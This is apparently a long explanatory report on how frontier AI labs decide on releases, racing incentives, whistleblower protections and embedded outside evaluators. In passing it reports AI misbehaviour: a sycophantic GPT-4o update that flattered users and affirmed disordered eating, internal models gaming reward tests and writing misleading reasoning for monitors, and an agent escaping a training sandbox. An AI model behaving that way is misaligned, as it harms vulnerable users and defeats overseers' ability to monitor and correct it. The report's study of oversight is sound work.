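| 4 | OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Slowed development and changed the terms of release | The Hugging Face break-in | Restrictions came within a day of the finding, but OpenAI was already tightening security |
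| 5 | Anthropic pauses releases and limits internal use, late 2026 | Delayed launches and staff access | Publicity and expected legislation | Staff found the classifiers too weak, but Anthropic gave few details |
| 6 | OpenAI pauses training, summer 2026 | Stopped some training for two weeks and the largest run for longer | The Hugging Face break-in | The accident forced the decision |
| 7 | Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Postponed a future model | Publicity or normal scheduling | No specific finding is public |

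## When release went ahead despite safety concerns, and why

Labs announce their own delays, but when a release goes ahead over objections, the public usually learns of it from former employees, anonymous staff or users who notice a problem. Few cases are known, and in most of them the evidence of danger was weak or incomplete when the company decided.

### GPT-4o and its launch date

GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then five months old, to a new model. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that testers squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

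OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the Preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been tight. The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April, the team had also agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In May, shortly after the launch, OpenAI had said that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks.

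The fallback was sensible because it made a bad result much easier to act on. But it protected the launch date as well as the public, and it helped only if one week was enough to find a problem. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results. OpenAI published the system card in August, almost three months after the launch.

Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and no one has reported a dangerous result that leaders ignored. The complaint is that a worrying result would have arrived too late for anyone to examine it properly. The Preparedness representative seemed to accept part of this criticism, saying the team had agreed afterwards not to do it that way again.

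### The sycophantic update

The clearest case of good figures outweighing doubts about a release came a year later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one exchange that Bloomberg reported and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retold, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

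OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision in unusual detail. During reinforcement learning, the company scored answers on a weighted mix of signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

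Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI's tests for deception and invented facts had served more to track progress than to stop a release.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the users seemed to like the update.
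- Some expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems. It had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was obvious. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

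The testers with doubts were experienced model designers, and the concerns that OpenAI describes were mainly about tone and style. Nobody had told management that the update might harm vulnerable people, so executives did not dismiss a clear warning from safety researchers. But the update was minor and another week of testing would have caused little disruption, so even a vague doubt was probably worth checking.

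OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and similar behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the usage figures look good. The software developer Willison (2025), who had found the company's first explanation thin, compared the second to a good engineering post-mortem. The promise seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because of deception.

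### Late safety reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. It did not publish a safety report until 16 April, when it released a six-page model card containing little about dangerous capabilities. In 2023, Google had promised the White House to publish reports on its significant new models. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told TechCrunch that the thin documentation suggested a race to the bottom. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul AI summit.

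Google said that the first release was an experiment to gather feedback, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would provide full documentation when the model became generally available. It also said it was meeting its public commitments. This defence relies too heavily on the word "experimental", because a model that anyone can use for free can do the same harm whatever the company calls it.

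xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report at all. A day earlier, the version of Grok then running on the social network X had been posting antisemitic messages. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report reckless. Both worked for competitors, but Marks conceded that other labs, including his own, had faults in this area too. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It gave Grok 4 a 43% rate of dishonesty on the MASK benchmark, which was inside the 50% limit in the risk framework that xAI issued at the same time.

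The delay in reporting prevented outsiders from checking the tests while the models were new and spreading fastest. When a lab publishes its limit and its score on the same day, six weeks after launch, nobody can tell from them whether the limit influenced the release. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or that anyone inside objected, and no objection from inside either company is public.

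### Staff fears in November 2026

More recently, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other staff feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

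They worried that reinforcement learning was making the models better at gaming the tests used to reward them. Some internal models also hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors, according to the sources.

OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed pretraining a model to improve security. Both replies are relevant because each company had recently given something up, but neither spokesperson explained what would happen if the safety staff and the chief executive disagreed about a model.

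Mills's anonymous sources described a fear about future decisions but did not identify a finding that executives had overruled. The two dozen sources are also a small fraction of the thousands of people who work at the two companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, these employees know much more about the unreleased models than any outsider. Some of them favour keeping the strongest models inside the labs, which would reduce misuse by customers but leave the companies with powerful systems that hardly anyone else could examine.

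### What in-house ethics staff have told researchers

Academics interviewed technology companies' ethics staff before most of these safety teams existed, and heard similar complaints. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed "ethics owners", their term for the people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. They found that these employees worked within three beliefs common in their industry: that technology can solve most problems, that talented people can be trusted to make good decisions, and that the market limits what a company can do. As a result, ethics tended to become a set of tools and checklists that did not threaten the business.

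In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. They found that companies often acted only after outside pressure such as bad press. It was unclear who was responsible for decisions, and performance metrics seldom rewarded ethics work, which some people did on top of their normal jobs.

The study that most closely matches conditions at the frontier labs is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* by Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023), based on interviews with 25 technology workers. The interviewees said that product launches took priority over ethics, that ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics companies reward, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on. People who raised concerns anyway took a personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised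 groups.

All three obstacles have appeared at OpenAI. GPT-4o's testers worked to a launch deadline, no metric supported the doubts about the sycophantic update, and the company has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. But the OpenAI examples come from a handful of publicised incidents, and the interview samples were small and not random. Most of the interviewees worked on problems such as unfair or biased systems, at companies where AI was one product among many.

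Frontier safety researchers are in some ways much better placed. Their work has prestige and sometimes a lot of computing power, and a test result can trigger a written rule about release. Their chief executives publicly say the danger is real. But they also face stronger commercial pressure, because the model they want to delay may be the company's main source of revenue. The studies' findings probably apply best to faults that no threshold covers, like sycophancy in April 2025, and least to a result like a high score on a bioweapons test.

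### When a delay pays

A lab might release a risky model even if its leaders understood the safety findings perfectly. Suppose safety researchers ask for a delay to fix a fault. The delay would lower the probability of a serious incident by some amount, Δp. The lab itself would lose L if the incident happened, and the delay would cost it C in sales and market position. A lab that considers only its own money delays if

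Δp × L > C

In an invented example, a six-week delay would cost a lab $600 million and lower the probability of an incident by two percentage points. The lab would bear $10 billion of the loss from an incident, so the delay is worth 0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million to it, and it releases the model. But if the incident would cost society $100 billion, the delay is worth $2 billion to society and the lab should have waited.

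| Case (invented numbers) | Fall in probability | Loss counted | Value of delay | Cost of delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own calculation | 2 points | $10 billion | $200 million | $600 million | Release |
| Society's calculation | 2 points | $100 billion | $2 billion | $600 million | Delay |
| Lab with stronger evidence | 7 points | $10 billion | $700 million | $600 million | Delay |
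| Lab with greater liability | 2 points | $40 billion | $800 million | $600 million | Delay |
| Lab whose rival also delays | 2 points | $10 billion | $200 million | $150 million | Delay |

The lab waits only if the delay reduces risk by at least six points (C divided by L), whereas society would want it to wait for a reduction of 0.6 points. When the reduction falls between those two figures, a lab acting in its own interest releases a model that everyone else would prefer it to hold, even if nobody at the lab is reckless or disbelieves the safety team.

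Safety researchers directly control only the evidence in this decision. They can raise management's estimate of Δp by showing that a fault is common, that it leads to real harm and that they know how to fix it. (Better evidence can also show that a fault matters less than they feared.) The fix is essential because a six-week delay without one leaves the risk unchanged. Amodei (2026) used similar reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

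Greater liability makes a lab bear more of the losses that would otherwise fall on society. Families and other plaintiffs are already trying to hold labs liable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Altman faced several lawsuits alleging negligence, wrongful death and product liability. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so liability alone cannot make a lab bear the full cost of a very large catastrophe.

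The table simplifies the costs and benefits to society. Part of the lab's $600 million would go to competitors when its customers switched, so society would not lose that part. But users would wait six weeks for something that might help them, and if they switched to a less careful lab's model, the delay might not reduce the overall risk by two points. Executives also care about reputation, their staff and, presumably, not hurting people. A chief executive who gave these enough weight would also delay in the first row's case.

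The calculation helps explain why OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fairly easily. C was small because a recent predecessor was already on sale, while the bad test results and the planned stock market listing pointed to a large Δp and L. A safety researcher with a weaker finding about a lab's first new model in a year would find it much harder to make the case for shelving it.

### The racing model

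How much a lab loses by delaying a release depends heavily on what its competitors do. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied an extreme version, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then avoids disaster with probability s.

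A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the teams dislike losing to each other. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows how capable everyone else is, and the leading team is ahead of the second by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore cuts safety and overtakes whenever s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which is the same as s being greater than d/e. The leader knows this, so the most safety it can afford is

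s = d / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.3 would lower that to 40%. If the lead stayed at 0.1 but enmity fell to 0.1, the leader would choose complete safety. These numbers are also only illustrative, but they show why a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, and why hostility between competitors adds to the danger.

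Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can giving teams more information. In a race between two teams with the greatest possible enmity, where skill and safety matter equally, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The chance averages 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win.

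Unlike the teams in the model, real labs release many AI systems, and the winner of one round doesn't take everything. Some safety work also makes a product better. The model counts only the winner's safety, but a disaster at a lab in second place would also hurt everyone. The model helps explain one pressure on the labs, but it is a poor guide to the actual probability of disaster.

Amodei thinks there is an opposing pressure, which he calls a race to the top. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's first one, though governments were also asking for them. The method seems less suited to commitments that would hold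 a company back. Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause training did not become an industry standard, and Anthropic later dropped it. Amodei also concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### Proposals for shared limits

In early September 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said he expected labs to slow development voluntarily, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported. Amodei then proposed a three-step plan. First, each lab would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He argued that coordination would give labs more time for safety work without losing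 their commercial advantage. In the invented example above, coordination lowers the cost of delay from $600 million to $150 million.

Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House later that month. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures could make later promises easier to check, but they don't specify how fast any company should move.

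Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) may become relative to humans. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. They said that in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

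A shared limit needs a shared measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each fragment that actually comes next, over N fragments, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss, which labs already track.

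Labs can measure perplexity before a model has learned to use tools or do much damage, but the measure misses everything the model learns afterwards in reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2, even though it was far more capable. He adds that scores from different labs are hard to compare because the labs use different data and divide text into fragments differently. He still thinks the measure is highly useful and wants every lab to publish its scores.

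On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is particularly awkward because reinforcement learning is one of the methods that most worried the employees in Mills's report, so a limit would need to cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

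Publishing the scores also shows rivals how far ahead or behind they are, which OpenAI acknowledged as a drawback. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, this knowledge can make labs less careful. But the model doesn't let labs make agreements, and real labs would need to know where each of them stood before they could agree on a limit. Publication therefore looks helpful if an agreement follows fairly soon, and possibly harmful if none does.

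Some critics doubt that the companies should design the limits at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A common limit could preserve the leader's position by stopping others from catching up. That would suit Anthropic commercially, though in the racing model a secure lead also allows the leader to be careful. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers OpenAI's evolving limits a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh if someone independent of the labs decides when a limit may move, but otherwise about right.

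The usual objection to a slowdown in the United States is competition from China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic limits would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The argument is probably right about companies that rely on copying, but it gives no reason to expect a Chinese lab with its own ideas and enough chips to slow down.

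How strict an agreement must be depends on what each lab would do if it believed its rivals were waiting. In the invented example, delay costs $150 million when the rival also delays and is worth $200 million, so each lab prefers to wait as long as it trusts the other. Reliable inspection might then be enough. If a matched delay still cost $300 million, each lab would gain by breaking the agreement while the other kept to it, and only a penalty would make both comply. OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. In his second essay, Amodei asks for legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Legislation could supply the penalty, but someone must first be able to check what the labs are doing.

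## How dissenting staff and outside evaluators check a lab

Few people outside a lab's management see how its unreleased models behave. Most are employees, and the rest are outside evaluators the lab has given access. Management can fire the employees and end the evaluators' access, so both groups need some protection before anyone can rely on them to report bad news.

### After losing the argument

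A safety researcher who thinks management has made a dangerous decision will usually try an internal reporting channel first. OpenAI has a published Raising Concerns Policy and a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Anthropic promised in 2024 to let staff anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with a route to the board for complaints about the officer in charge of the policy. These channels suit a clear breach, such as a required test that nobody ran. They are less useful when the researcher thinks the remaining risk is too high, because the people reviewing the complaint may be the ones who accepted that risk. Anonymity also doesn't help much if only four people worked on the evaluation.

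The next step is the board, which can overrule the chief executive. A researcher who goes to the board must bypass several managers, and has little protection beyond company policy if they take it badly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent some directors a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. By his account, the human resources department reprimanded him, and the company cited the memo when it fired him in April 2024. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal, which followed an allegation of leaking.

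A lab loses some control over a safety concern when a researcher reports it to a regulator. The law protects this route better than the others, but only for certain people and certain dangers. A researcher who suffers retaliation may still spend years in court, and the agency that receives the report may have no one who can judge it.

Publishing a concern reaches everyone at once but gives the researcher the least protection. Confidentiality agreements cover most of what a researcher knows about an unreleased model, so the lab can dismiss or sue someone who discloses it. The details that would convince outsiders might also help an attacker. Talking anonymously to a reporter is safer for the researcher but makes the claim harder for readers to judge.

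A researcher who resigns no longer has to fear dismissal, but gives up their salary, any unvested shares, and access to the models. The lab also loses someone who would have objected next time.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company, and they were not supposed to reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, they risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left in spring 2024, and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

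Vox reported the terms in mid-May. Within a week, OpenAI had dropped them and released most former employees from the promise. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past agreements contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

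In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were perfectly legal. They asked the labs to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
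- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would decide when the other routes had failed. But without it, a lab can meet all the other requests and still keep the public from hearing anything.

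### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned parts of the first two requests into law. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against "covered employees" who report certain dangers, and from using contracts that stop them from reporting.

A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety researchers at a lab would qualify. A product engineer who found evidence of such a risk might not, and a contractor would not, because contractors are not employees. Employees outside the definition can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly covers reports of suspected lawbreaking.

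The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53, including by breaking its own published safety framework. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control.

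The second ground is probably more useful, because it is much easier for a researcher to show that the lab skipped a test it had promised to run than to show that a model might kill 50 people. Neither ground fits every safety dispute. An OpenAI employee who feared in April 2025 that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would harm vulnerable users would have had trouble using either.

The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

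Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. This makes it harder for a middle manager to keep a warning from directors, though directors can still choose not to act on it.

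The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties in May 2025. He had written to OpenAI the summer before about its employment agreements, after whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the terms discouraged staff from contacting regulators. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees. It would also protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Someone who lost their job for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which convenes in January 2027.

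Until then, researchers have to rely on federal laws written for other purposes. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the commission, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained the Sarbanes-Oxley protection when the company went public in November 2026. It would cover an employee who reported a false statement to investors about safety, but not one who reported a danger that Anthropic had honestly disclosed.

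### What public resignations achieved

Kokotajlo had the clearest success. His refusal to sign OpenAI's exit terms helped expose them, and the company withdrew them within days of the first report. He had identified a specific clause that outsiders could read and the company could delete without delaying any product.

The effect of Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in the same month is harder to assess. Eleven days after he published his criticisms, OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee. The timing suggests that the departures influenced the decision, but the company was about to train its next model and may have already planned the committee. Either way, the original committee, which included Altman, was a poor answer to Leike's complaint.

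In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court for permission to file a brief opposing the company's plan to end its non-profit parent's control of the business. Other former employees joined the public campaign against the plan. In May, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit because they, unlike the former employees, could block the restructuring. The former employees gave them evidence of what OpenAI had told its staff about the non-profit's role.

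Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and warned in a public letter that the world was in peril. The letter was widely read, but he did not name any decision he wanted Anthropic to reverse, and the letter is not known to have changed the company's policy.

Resignations have worked best when the person leaving could point to a document and ask for a particular change. A researcher worried about an unreleased model can rarely do this because the relevant documents are confidential. Some people who left labs now work on outside checks. Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how labs should treat the evaluators they let in.

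### From outside testing to embedded assessors

Outside testers have examined frontier models since at least GPT-4. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it gave METR, Apollo Research and other testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required testers to get written approval before publishing their work and to treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers regardless of their results, and some declined.

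Outside review can change what a lab does. While preparing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for harm. Outside reviewers examined the method, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of their recommendations.

A tester who receives a nearly finished model learns little about what happened earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a lab's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by sending prompts to a model. An evaluator with access to training is also more likely to notice that a model can tell when it is being tested.

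An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside the lab with access close to an employee's. In a three-week trial in the summer of 2026, Rein and Kaufman found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI has since widened that monitoring. In September, after Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

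### OpenAI's first four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. This includes examining whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI is providing selected models, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour.

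METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second METR project, still preliminary when OpenAI announced it, would test the monitoring again.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing some of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, along with their raw chains of thought and safety case documents. Transluce acknowledges that this is not comparable to employee-level access. A broader assessment should follow in early 2027.

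Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may well make models safer, but it's closer to consulting than to an independent check.

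Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take a dispute over access or redactions to executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise it with the committee directly if that is not enough. Transluce will also give the committee its unredacted findings. This is perhaps the best part of the agreement, because it gives the committee a source of information outside the company.

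OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for an evaluator and working for the company it evaluates, in either order. Without one, an assessor might go easy on a future employer. American law similarly bars an accounting firm, in general, from auditing a company whose finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. Frontier AI needs such a rule even more, because labs and evaluators hire from the same small group of specialists and the labs pay far more than non-profits can.

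Assessors have better publication rights than testers had in 2025. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affected its conclusions, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the agreement. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models, the systems that most need outside scrutiny.

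OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026). A delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers. It's harder to justify when assessors find that the company ignored its own procedures.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee has told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance may contact the assessors, but the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

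Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

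By December, Apollo, one of the assessors, was complaining publicly. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result. The complaint counts against the programme, but it shows that OpenAI has not stopped its assessors from criticising it. Mowshowitz's judgement seems fair. He says the programme is voluntary and its evaluators are credible, but that it falls short of what Altman pledged.

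### Anthropic's evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic started giving METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions, but it can require the removal of some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

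METR had already criticised Anthropic in public. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had given METR confidential material for the review, and METR's decision to publish an unfavourable conclusion anyway is better evidence of its independence than a promise in a contract would be.

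METR has also accepted more restrictive terms when it needed several labs to cooperate. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, labs provided their most capable internal models and then approved which confidential information METR could disclose. They could also withdraw quietly. These terms probably persuaded more labs to take part, but a lab with something embarrassing to hide could have left without readers knowing.

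Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, which is far more than any non-profit evaluator is likely to have.

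Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which has more than 100 signatories, also rules out any other significant business between the two. Accenture makes money by helping companies adopt AI, and it has a large joint business with Anthropic that sells Claude to those companies. A very critical report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Its engineers may still find faults that non-profits would miss, particularly in how businesses use the model, but its favourable findings should carry less weight than METR's.

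### Government testers and the Illinois audits

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests models for dangerous abilities and looks for weaknesses in their safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a similar role in the US Department of Commerce. Neither depends on fees from the labs, and their staff can work with classified information about threats that a non-profit would not have.

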